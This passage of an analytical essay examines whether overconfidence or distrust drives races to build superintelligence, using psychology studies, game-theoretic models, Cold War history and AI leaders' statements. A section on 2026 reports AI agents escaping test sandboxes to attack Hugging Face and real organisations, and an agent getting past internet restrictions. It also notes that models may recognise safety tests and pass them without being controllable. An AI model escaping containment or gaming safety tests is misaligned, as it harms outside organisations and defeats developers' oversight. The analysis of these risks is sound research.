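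Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, found that people who have a lot of control underestimate it. Collins, in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes an experiment in which participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. They overestimated their control when clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time, and underestimated it when clicking worked 85% of the time. Gino and colleagues attribute this to people estimating their control imperfectly. People with almost no control can only be far off by overestimating it, and people with almost complete control can only be far off by underestimating it.

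Journals have retracted several of Gino's other papers over doubts about the data. Gino handled all the data files for this paper, according to Moore on Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators report who handled the data in their joint work. Moore adds that a direct replication of the paper's second study largely reproduced the results.

In the running example, a laboratory with an 85% chance of control believes it has 95%, whereas participants in the mouse experiment underestimated their control when it was high. But they could click repeatedly and see what happened, while a developer can't build a superintelligence many times to learn how often it stays under control. The experiment suggests that developers will be overconfident if such systems turn out to be nearly uncontrollable, and will worry too much if they are fairly easy to control.

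An illusion of control need not come from an inflated view of oneself. In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* (Yon, Bunce and Press, 2020), 48 people moved a hand in a circle while watching a dot on a screen. The dot followed the hand in half the trials and replayed a movement from an earlier trial in the rest. Participants said they controlled the dot in 88% of the trials where they did and 36% of those where they didn't. They tended to make this mistake when the replayed movement happened to resemble their own, and a tendency to claim control regardless of the evidence did not help explain the mistakes any further.

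Developers face a similar problem, because a model may do what they want for reasons they don't know. Rendall and colleagues point out that many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, and that leading models can often tell when they are being tested. Suppose there is an 85% chance that a new system is controllable, and that a controllable system always passes a certain safety test. If an uncontrollable system would pass only 30% of the time, the developer should raise its estimate to 95% after a pass. But if an uncontrollable system would recognise the test and pass 80% of the time, the estimate should rise only to 88%. A developer that assumes 30% when the true figure is 80% will be overconfident, even if it reasons correctly from that assumption.

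### How the perceived cost of losing control affects racing

Losing control could be much worse than losing a race. Roussel and colleagues allow for this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint of May 2026 that had not undergone peer review. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost all economically useful work. Each state chooses whether to race or to pause for the sake of safety. The outcome depends on:

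- the capability gap, or how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard, which determines each state's chance of winning
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 to 1
- the cost of losing control, C, which both states suffer and which the model measures against the benefit of a safe win
- technological uncertainty, which makes a lead or a burst of speed count for less.

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a loss of control is worth −C to both states. Racing carries a 15% risk that the winner loses control, and pausing carries none. If both states pause, one of them still wins the whole prize, and each has the same chance of winning as if both had raced.

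In a winner-take-all contest between two evenly matched states, with little technological uncertainty (0.1 on the model's scale), a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) and pausing is worth 0.5, so racing is better if C is below about 1.6. If the rival is racing, pausing cuts a state's chance of winning to 18% and is better only if C is above about 8.9. The table gives these thresholds for the model's four strategic situations, alongside those for a frontrunner with a 90% chance of winning.

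| Situation | What the states do | C if the states are evenly matched | C if the frontrunner has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to; otherwise both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not arise |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | Does not arise | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

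In the model, C is an objective fact, but states act on what they believe C is. Suppose the true value of C for two evenly matched states is 10. If both know this, both pause. If they think it is 5, they pause only if they trust each other, and if they think it is 1, they race.

Underestimating the probability of losing control has the same effect as underestimating the cost. If the states believe the risk from racing is 5% when it is really 15%, and racing speeds them up just as much, a joint pause holds only if C is above 6.8. If they knew the true risk, a C above 1.6 would be enough. They may therefore race when they should have been willing to pause.

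The 15% figure is an assumption. Roussel and colleagues defend it with surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. But those answers were about advanced AI in general, so they don't show how much of the danger comes from racing, or that a pause would remove all of it.

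In this model, overconfidence about winning can make states more willing to pause, while overconfidence about control has no such benefit. When two evenly matched states each believe they have an 80% chance of winning, a joint pause holds if C is above just 0.04, and both states pause whatever the other does if C is above 2.9. A state that already expects to win gains little from extra speed, and pausing doesn't require it to give up any of the prize. An overconfident government might therefore refuse to share the benefits of AI but agree to slow down.

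Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly see losing control of AI as a serious danger. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, and the AI safety institutes that governments began setting up in 2023. But most of their evidence about governments dates from 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues write that the current Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended.

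### The belief that only one's own side is careful

Fear of losing control can also give a developer a reason to race if it thinks that it would be careful and its rivals would not. Rendall and colleagues discuss a version of this argument from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In 2024 he urged the United States to build a healthy lead over China, partly so that it could use some of that lead to make its systems safe.

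Suppose a laboratory thinks it would have a 5% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it built, and that its rival would have a 40% chance. If the laboratory races and has an even chance of finishing first, it puts the risk of disaster at 22.5%. If it holds back and its chance of finishing first drops to 20%, it puts the risk at 33%. With these estimates, even a laboratory that cared only about preventing a disaster would choose to race.

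Its rival may reason the same way. If the real risk in a race is 15% whoever wins, and the two could have reduced it to 5% by slowing down together, they have tripled the risk while each believes it is making the world safer. This is overplacement about caution, which is harder to correct than overplacement about the quality of models because there is no agreed test of how careful a laboratory would be with a system that doesn't exist yet.

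The belief that a rival is less careful isn't always a mistake. If five laboratories differ in how careful they are, four are right to think that at least one rival is less careful. The least careful one may also decide the outcome. If each laboratory had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead with it would be 41%. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects working on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

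But if two rivals each think they are the more careful one, at least one of them is wrong. A rival's intentions are also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't appear to be racing to superintelligence, but may feel compelled to start if it thinks the United States is.

Aschenbrenner's plan also requires the leader to know how large its lead is. A laboratory that thinks it is eight months ahead might plan to spend six months on safety. If it is only two months ahead, it will either fall behind or abandon the safety work when it discovers the mistake. Overconfidence about winning can therefore produce overconfidence about control, because the laboratory counts on time it doesn't have.

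### The containment failures of 2026

In 2026, developers found that they could not always contain the models they already had. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, the earliest in April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

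In each case, developers relied on a barrier that failed. But nobody has published how confident the developers were in these barriers beforehand, or how many similar tests went well. A developer who correctly estimates that each test has a 99.9% chance of staying contained still has about a 63% chance of at least one escape in a thousand tests. Some of the failures came from setup errors, which are easier to fix than a model that nobody can control.

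The delays in noticing these incidents are more worrying. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company established on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, which had ended a week earlier. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July. Some of Anthropic's incidents went undisclosed for months. A developer that doesn't know its models have escaped will keep believing it controls them, and the absence of known escapes will look like evidence of good containment.

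Defenders of the developers can reply that overconfident companies would not have acted as these did afterwards. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Both companies also publish risk assessments of their models. In August, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest level of hacking risk on the company's own scale, and in September it confirmed that the model had.

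A company gives something up when it pauses, so a pause is better evidence of what it believes than a public statement. In the running example, a laboratory that puts its chance of finishing first at 80% stops preferring a race to an even split once its confidence that it can control its AI drops from 95% to below 88%. A few bad incidents could plausibly cause such a drop. But these pauses came after the failures, so they show that companies can revise their beliefs, not that the beliefs were accurate to begin with. A company that expects to keep its lead can also pause for a few weeks without giving up the race. OpenAI's warning about Astra concerned what the model could do, not whether OpenAI could contain it.

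OpenAI had another failure within a month of restarting its largest training run. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the affected run and announced a much broader pause in work on its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests. The August safeguards had evidently been weaker than OpenAI thought, although this time it reported the breach within days.

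## Confidence in winning or fear of falling behind

A company may know that its safeguards are weak, think its chance of winning is no better than even, and still race because it doesn't trust its rivals to stop if it does. This distrust is the main alternative to overconfidence as an explanation of racing, and it can lead companies to race even when they judge their chances of winning correctly.

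### When a deal may not hold

In a commitment problem, a deal would benefit both sides, but at least one side can't trust the other to keep it. Fearon found essentially two reasons why fully rational states might fight: commitment problems and private information. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that states may be unable to bind themselves to an agreement and may later gain by breaking it.

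Suppose an actor has square-root utility and a rival offers it half the prize. The actor thinks the deal has a 60% chance of holding and expects to get nothing if it collapses. The offer's expected utility is 0.6 × 0.707, or about 0.42, so the actor prefers to race if it thinks its chance of winning is above 42%. An actor that knows the contest is even will therefore race.

| Chance that the deal holds | Actor turns down half the prize if its chance of winning is above | Share it would need in an even contest |
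|---|---|---|
| 100% | 71% | 25% |
| 90% | 64% | 31% |
| 75% | 53% | 44% |
| 60% | 42% | 69% |
| 50% | 35% | 100% |

Two evenly matched rivals who both judge their chances correctly can settle only if each thinks the deal has at least a 71% chance of holding, because below that each would need more than half of what they are dividing.

The assumption that a collapse leaves the actor with nothing is pessimistic. If the race instead resumes, and the rival's head start from cheating lowers the actor's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, the actor turns down half the prize only if it puts its original chance above 57%. An actor that correctly estimated 50% would take the deal. Distrust therefore explains a race between rivals that estimate their chances correctly only if they expect cheating to almost decide the race.

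*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains several views on how much a leader in AI could take from everyone else. In his chapter, Fearon argues that AGI won't end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers, so even a state with a huge economic and military advantage couldn't safely invade a rival with nuclear weapons. That should make being cheated less frightening, but it would also make losing a race less frightening. If the loser keeps 10% of the prize in either case, the threshold for racing falls from 42% to 37%.

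Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this description because they think racing is so dangerous that it isn't in anyone's interest, even the likely winner's.

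Even if they are right, distrust could still lead to a race. Suppose the danger cuts the payoff from racing alone to 2.5. Holding back is now the best reply to a rival who holds back, but an actor should do so only if it thinks there is more than an 80% chance that its rival will too. (These numbers only illustrate the logic, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into theirs beyond the order.)

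### Promises from a rival that is getting stronger

A rival may sincerely intend to keep a deal and still have a reason to break it later. Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie three kinds of war. A declining state may attack before its rival grows stronger. Either side may attack to gain the advantage of striking first. States may also fight over something that would change the balance of power, as the Golan Heights did in 1967.

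Suppose A and B are evenly matched today, but both know that B will have an 80% chance of winning next year. They could divide the prize equally now, but next year B could threaten to compete unless A accepted new terms. With only a 20% chance of winning, A would then settle for as little as 4% of the prize. Competing today is worth as much to A as a guaranteed 25%, so A competes.

B would promise to leave A with 40%, and both would be better off if A could believe it. But *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

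This matters for AI because a lead could grow quickly if AI systems took over much of the work of improving AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that both of Fearon's mechanisms create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, and that commitment problems contribute more to that risk.

The shift in power doesn't have to be real. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage would have the same reason to act as A does. So the distrust explanation can apply whether or not the government is mistaken.

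### What would tell the explanations apart

If overconfidence causes racing, a government that believes it has an 80% chance of winning will turn down half the prize even if the deal is certain to hold. If distrust is the cause, a government that believes it has a 50% chance will accept half once it thinks the deal is at least 71% likely to hold. The two explanations also lead to different predictions about who refuses to settle and how better information would affect racing.

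| | Overconfidence about winning | Distrust of any deal |
|---|---|---|
| Who is most likely to refuse a deal | Actors who think they are ahead | Actors who expect to fall behind if they stop |
| Effect of better information about relative strength | Makes a deal easier | Makes little difference, or makes conflict more likely |
| Effect of an agreement that each side can check | Makes little difference | Makes a deal possible |

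The row about who refuses is the least reliable guide to whether confidence or fear is driving an actor, because a leader that expects a rival to overtake it also has a reason to race, even if it judges its chances accurately. An actor's speed is no better a guide, because an overconfident player in a two-sided contest may try less hard.

A more useful test is to see what happens when rivals have better information. Powell uses this test against explanations of war based on private information, which imply that fighting should stop once the two sides have learned how strong they are. But of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Powell quotes Fearon's observation that, after a few years, fighters on both sides usually understand each other's capabilities and resolve quite well.

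Powell also discusses the 1930s, when Britain and France made growing concessions to Hitler, partly because they didn't know how much he wanted. War came as Britain grew more certain of what he wanted. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

This example concerns a rival's aims, whereas overconfidence about winning concerns its strength. Better information about strength could still help two rivals who both overrate themselves. But if they learn that the other side does not intend to keep its word, they are more likely to fight.

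Offering the leading AI powers a deal they could verify would be the clearest test, but nobody has yet done so. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues' collection, argue that such a deal would be very hard to design. Military and civilian uses of AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisably different from civilian ones, for instance through distinct hardware, and exclude those who don't comply.

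Checking an agreement also costs something. Powell notes that a state may prefer war to peace if it would otherwise have to pay for deterrence forever, and the cost of permanent inspections could similarly lead an actor to prefer racing to a deal. Suppose inspections raise the chance that a deal will hold from 60% to 90%, but use up a fifth of each side's half. The deal is worth 0.9 × √0.4, or 0.57, to an actor with square-root utility. An actor that thought it had an even chance of winning the race would accept the deal, but one that thought it had a 60% chance would still race.

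### A little of both

Many actors could be slightly too optimistic about racing and slightly too pessimistic about pausing. Suppose two evenly matched rivals can agree to split the prize equally. The deal has an 80% chance of holding, and if it collapses, the victim gets nothing. Each rival believes that it has a 55% chance of winning a race and that the deal has only a 75% chance of holding.

| Beliefs | Value of racing | Value of the deal | Choice |
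|---|---|---|---|
| Both accurate | 0.50 | 0.57 | Settle |
| Too optimistic about winning | 0.55 | 0.57 | Settle |
| Too pessimistic about the deal | 0.50 | 0.53 | Settle |
| Both errors | 0.55 | 0.53 | Race |

Two errors of five percentage points are enough to start a race here, although neither would alone. This makes overconfidence more dangerous than the 71% threshold suggests, because that threshold assumes a deal that is certain to hold. Either better evidence about who is ahead or a more trustworthy deal would prevent the race, so the two explanations aren't really competing in such a case.

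The two errors may also have a common source. People who think well of their own side may believe it is more capable and more honest than its rival, and so expect their side to win a race and the rival to cheat during a pause.

However, some kinds of confidence reduce the fear of being cheated. A laboratory that thinks it is far ahead may believe it could catch a rival cheating in time and still win. Optimism and distrust reinforce each other most when the leader believes it is ahead, but only slightly, which is how several American officials and analysts have described the gap with China.

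### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave when speed is risky. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more money that round. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

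Whoever had gone further won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players got half each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk rose with the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who chose Unsafe half the time faced half the maximum.

The table shows each player's expected earnings if both always made the same choice in a nine-round race, the average length under these rules. The last column shows how often players actually chose Unsafe from the second round on.

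| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 units | 61 units | 64% |
| 60% | 59 units | 27 units | 56% |
| 90% | 59 units | 7 units | 56% |

At the two higher risk levels, players do far better if both are cautious than if both are reckless, but each can gain by being slightly less careful than the other. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, a player who chooses Unsafe once against an opponent who always plays Safe wins the whole prize, with a 10% risk of a setback. That player can expect about 99 units instead of 59. So players could be tempted to play Unsafe even if they don't overrate their chances of winning.

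Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting the data, and the data supported neither. They had expected fewer Unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and had expected people's attitudes to risk to predict their choices.

The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum risk later. This group chose Unsafe more often than either of the other two, and the difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.049 after correction for multiple comparisons). But 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the group with a 60% maximum, and the difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk.

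The hypothesis about risk attitudes failed, which matters for the argument that risk-averse actors should avoid racing. Participants had first chosen among six coin-toss gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. On average they chose close to the third, which paid 20 or 44. An actor with square-root utility, like the one in the running example, would have chosen the fourth, which paid 16 or 52, if it considered only this money. The participants were therefore more cautious than that actor, but they still chose Unsafe more than half the time. But a single choice between gambles is a rough measure of attitude to risk, and the stakes were small.

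Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In one analysis, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round by about 2.4. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

Part of the opponent effect may reflect lasting differences between pairs. In the models that also included interactions between the players' previous choices and their positions, the multiple was between 1.8 and 1.9 when the player's own last choice had been Safe. When an analysis allowed some pairs to be consistently more reckless than others, the multiple fell to about 1.3 and was no longer statistically significant.

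The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048). In another version, the effect was smaller and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.11). For players whose own last choice had been Unsafe, the estimates link a larger lead to slightly more Unsafe choices. In the simplest version, which gave one average effect for all players, being ahead did not reduce Unsafe choices.

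Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these analyses were exploratory and don't establish causes. They also built a simulation in which players copy successful strategies. When the maximum risk was low, always choosing Unsafe did best. When it was high, the best strategy was to start with Safe and then do whatever the opponent had done last. The simulated players have no beliefs about winning, so recklessness can spread in the model without overconfidence.

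We can't tell from the experiment whether overconfidence also played a part, because nobody asked the participants how likely they thought they were to win. In a survey afterwards, they reported whether they had expected their opponent to choose Safe or Unsafe more often, which is closer to a measure of trust. Participants also couldn't negotiate or make binding promises, so the results show how people race when no settlement is available, but not whether they would have turned one down.

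### German bombs and Soviet missiles

Americans have several times raced against a rival they overrated. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb. Scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission a few months earlier. Many scientists who later joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, feared that Germany was ahead. But the German army concluded in early 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and German research stayed small.

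The project could have been justified without the mistake about Germany's progress. If a deal has no chance of holding, an actor should race however low its chance of winning, and few people in Washington would have trusted Hitler to keep an agreement not to build a bomb. But fear of Germany doesn't explain everything that followed. In November 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project once he learned that the Germans had given up, but almost everyone else carried on, and the United States used the bomb against Japan, which had no serious prospect of building one.

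In the mid-1950s, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred heavy bombers by the end of the decade. The Soviets built fewer than 200. At a 1955 air show, they had apparently flown the same planes past more than once to make the force look larger. The American air force wanted more bombers of its own, so it had little incentive to doubt what its observers saw.

The "missile gap" was a larger error. In early 1960, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have between 140 and 200 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on the claim that the United States was falling behind. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the real number was probably four.

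These cases are the opposite of overconfidence about winning and show that officials don't always overestimate their own side. Friedman found that people tend to overrate whatever possibility they are asked about, and this may have contributed to the error. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also encouraged the error by boasting about his missiles.

Overrating a rival shouldn't lead to a race on its own, because it makes a government willing to settle for less. A government with square-root utility that puts its chance of winning at 30% should accept a deal for half the prize, even if the deal has only a 43% chance of holding. Fear of a rival makes racing attractive only when the government also deeply distrusts that rival or sees no deal to accept.

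The missile gap is also weak evidence that better information slows a race. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap in the Soviet Union's favour, and satellite photographs soon supported him. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. If fear of being behind had been the main reason for the build-up, the new estimates should have slowed it more. Distrust of Soviet intentions, pressure from the armed forces and the advantages of being well ahead could all have kept it going.

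### What AI leaders say about the race

Public statements about AI mix confidence with alarm. In January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Six months later, the government's AI Action Plan opened by describing a race for global dominance. In its comments on the plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and argued that the right policies would ensure that American-led AI prevailed over China's.

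Such statements may not show whether the speaker is overconfident or afraid, because both talk of dominance and warnings about China can help to win contracts, subsidies or lighter regulation. Scale AI had won a $249 million deal with the defence department in 2022. OpenAI invoked China in support of every proposal in its comments, including looser copyright rules for training data.

In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

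Companies with different interests also draw opposite conclusions from the same race. Anthropic wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, so that China doesn't build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both companies may be sincere, since people who believe a policy is right may end up working for companies that benefit from it. But it is hard to infer beliefs from speeches when each company's position matches its interests.

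Suppose companies that privately expect to win warn about losing to China in 80% of their requests for government help, and companies that expect to lose do so in 90% of theirs. An observer who initially thought a company was equally likely to expect either outcome should, after hearing the warning, put the chance that it expects to lose at only 53%.

Governments also know that their rivals are listening, so they may bluff to get better terms or hide their ambitions to appear peaceful.

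China's published plans are therefore weak evidence too, but they don't describe the race to AGI that many Americans think they are in. Transformer reports that the country's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI across the economy. The latest five-year plan says only that China will explore paths to general AI. The government has also made no move to pool the country's computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led attempt to build AGI. The absence of such a move is better evidence than the plans because pooling would be hard to hide. However, the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have said they want to build AGI.

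Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that advocates of racing commonly claim China would race whatever the United States did. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Mateusz argues that following this advice could start the race the commission thought it was responding to. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the Action Plan's opening line had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

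### The calls to slow down in 2026

The tone changed in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat. At the end of the month, the Associated Press reported, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

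Amodei's proposal looks like a response to a commitment problem. Anthropic acted alone on the step that would slow it only slightly, and left the slowdown itself to an agreement with its rivals. A company that feared losing its place by stopping first would do the same, even if it judged its chances accurately. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that AI self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". If so, leads could grow quickly, and companies would find it harder to trust each other's promises.

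However, a company that was overconfident about winning could make the same proposal, since a joint slowdown would preserve the lead it believed it had. Amodei also had other reasons to call for a slower pace, such as reassuring the public after his company's containment failures or shaping regulation before others did. To tell whether he was overconfident, we would need to know what Anthropic would accept under an agreement it trusted. If it refused an equal share of the benefits even then, distrust could not explain the refusal.

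The employees' open letter "Pacing the Frontier" is probably better evidence of sincere worry, because employees who sign such a letter risk annoying their employer and have no product to sell to the government. But readers can learn little from it, or from the other staff protests, about who the signatories expected to win.

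## Whether racing corrects the optimism that started it

Letters and speeches reveal little about who the rivals expect to win, but the race may reveal more because each battle, launch or product release is evidence of who is stronger. If this evidence brings the rivals closer to agreement about their chances of winning, overconfidence could start a race without keeping it going.

### Fighting as a way to measure strength

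Blainey and Wittman both expected fighting to resolve the disagreement about strength that had caused it. But Wittman argued that the side winning battles demands more, so a victory that makes the loser more willing to settle can also make the winner less willing.

Alastair Smith and Allan Stam modelled a war between sides that start from different priors. Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, describes an early version of their model, in which the two sides fight a costly battle whenever they fail to agree and revise their beliefs once they see who won. Eventually they agree on who is likely to win the war, and they settle. Battles are especially important when rivals have no common prior, because a leader who dismisses his opponent's confidence as a mistake can still learn from losing a battle.

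In Slantchev's model, the two sides take turns making offers and fight over one military objective after each refusal. One side knows how likely it is to win each battle. The other knows only that its opponent may be weak, moderately strong or very strong. It can learn from the battles, which are hard to fake but depend partly on luck, and from its opponent's offers and refusals, which can be more revealing but may be bluffs. Slantchev concludes that fighting loses its purpose once the two sides agree on how likely each outcome is, even if they haven't agreed on who will win.

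In *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, Slantchev claimed that a moderately strong opponent would soon reveal its strength by making an acceptable offer, while a very strong one would make an offer that the other side was bound to refuse. Slantchev (2006) acknowledged in a correction that the proof was wrong. A side that received the acceptable offer would realise that its opponent was only moderately strong and hold out for more. If both sides are patient, a moderately strong opponent may therefore prefer to pretend to be very strong. The uninformed side can still learn from battles and from which of its own offers the opponent accepts, but more slowly than Slantchev had claimed.

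The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 fits this account fairly well. Tsar Nicholas II kept hoping for victory through a series of defeats. In March 1905 Russia lost the battle of Mukden, where the two armies together suffered more than 150,000 casualties, and in May it lost most of the fleet it had sent from the Baltic. The two countries made peace that September. Russia still had far more men in reserve and Japan was running out of money, so they could settle without agreeing that Japan would have won a longer war. But the tsar learned slowly, lowering his expectations only after more than a year of defeats. The account also doesn't fit the long civil wars that Powell cites.

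### How many results a deal requires

Suppose rivals A and B are each 90% sure of being the stronger, the stronger will win the race, and racing destroys a fifth of the prize. With square-root utility, racing with a chance p of winning is worth the same as a guaranteed 0.8 × p² of the prize, so each demands 65% of the prize not to race. Public results then start to arrive, each twice as likely if B is stronger than if A is. By Bayes' rule, every result halves the odds A gives itself of being the stronger and doubles the odds B gives itself.

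| Results for B | A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | Share A demands | Share B demands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 65% | 65% | 130% |
| 1 | 82% | 95% | 54% | 72% | 125% |
| 2 | 69% | 97% | 38% | 76% | 114% |
| 3 | 53% | 99% | 22% | 78% | 100.2% |
| 4 | 36% | 99% | 10% | 79% | 89% |

After three results, the rivals' demands still add up to slightly more than the whole prize. The fourth result makes a deal possible, with A getting between 10% and 21%. B's demands rise with each result, as Wittman expected, but they can't rise much because B was so confident at the start. They can never exceed 80%, because even a rival certain to win would collect only that much, while A's demands can fall to zero. Two risk-neutral rivals with the same beliefs would need five results before a deal was possible.

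In practice, some results will favour each side. Suppose each result favours the stronger side two times in three. A result for A then cancels a result for B, and a deal becomes possible once either side is four results ahead. This takes about 11 results on average, and the stronger side is the one ahead 94% of the time.

### Why optimists wait

Even when a deal is possible, an optimist may prefer to wait for the other side to change its mind. The economist Muhamet Yildiz analyses this in *Waiting to Persuade* (2004). Two players bargain over a prize, and chance decides who makes the offer in each round. The more offers a player expects to make, the larger the share he expects. Each player expects to make more of the offers than the other expects him to. Neither knows anything the other doesn't, and both revise their beliefs as they see who makes the offers.

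An optimist who trusts his own beliefs must expect events to prove him right, so he expects his opponent to change her mind. If he expects this to happen soon enough, he would rather wait than compromise. She is waiting for him to change his mind for the same reason. Yildiz proves that the players always reach agreement on a date fixed from the start, and never earlier. That date comes when they are learning so slowly that waiting is no longer worthwhile, even if their beliefs still differ.

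Suppose each player thinks he has an 80% chance of making any given offer, and believes this about as firmly as if he had already watched ten rounds. Each round of delay shrinks the remaining prize by 1%. Yildiz's results imply that the players will agree after at most 13 rounds, when their estimates of their own chances still add up to 126%. If they started out as sure as if they had watched 57 rounds, they would agree at once.

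Stubborn optimists settle immediately in this model because neither expects the other to budge. Yildiz proved in an earlier paper that players who will remain optimistic for long enough agree immediately, but that theorem covers bargaining in which neither side can get anything without the other's consent. A rival in a race can try to win the whole prize alone, so stubborn optimism may lead it to race rather than settle.

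The hope of persuading the other side can also prevent a deal that both rivals would prefer to racing. Suppose A and B are again each 90% sure of being the stronger, but a race would destroy two fifths of the prize. Each would accept 49% of the prize rather than race, so an even split would satisfy both. Now suppose a test next year will show for certain who is stronger, and both expect to agree afterwards to give the stronger 80% of the prize and the weaker 20%. Each would then value waiting as much as a guaranteed 72% of the prize, so both would refuse an even split today, even if the delay destroyed up to 30% of the prize. If they knew they were equally likely to be the stronger, waiting would be worth only 45% to each, and they would accept the even split.

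A known date can encourage this kind of delay. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz 2011) describes how optimists with a deadline put off agreement until the last moment, and *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (Simsek and Yildiz 2014) finds a similar delay before elections. However, *Optimism, Deadline Effect, and Stochastic Deadlines* (Yildiz 2004) shows that the delay disappears if nobody knows when the deadline will come and the players can make offers very frequently. Governments that disagree about AI may therefore have more reason to wait for an election or a scheduled launch than for the end of the race, whose date nobody knows.

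### What counts as a result in AI

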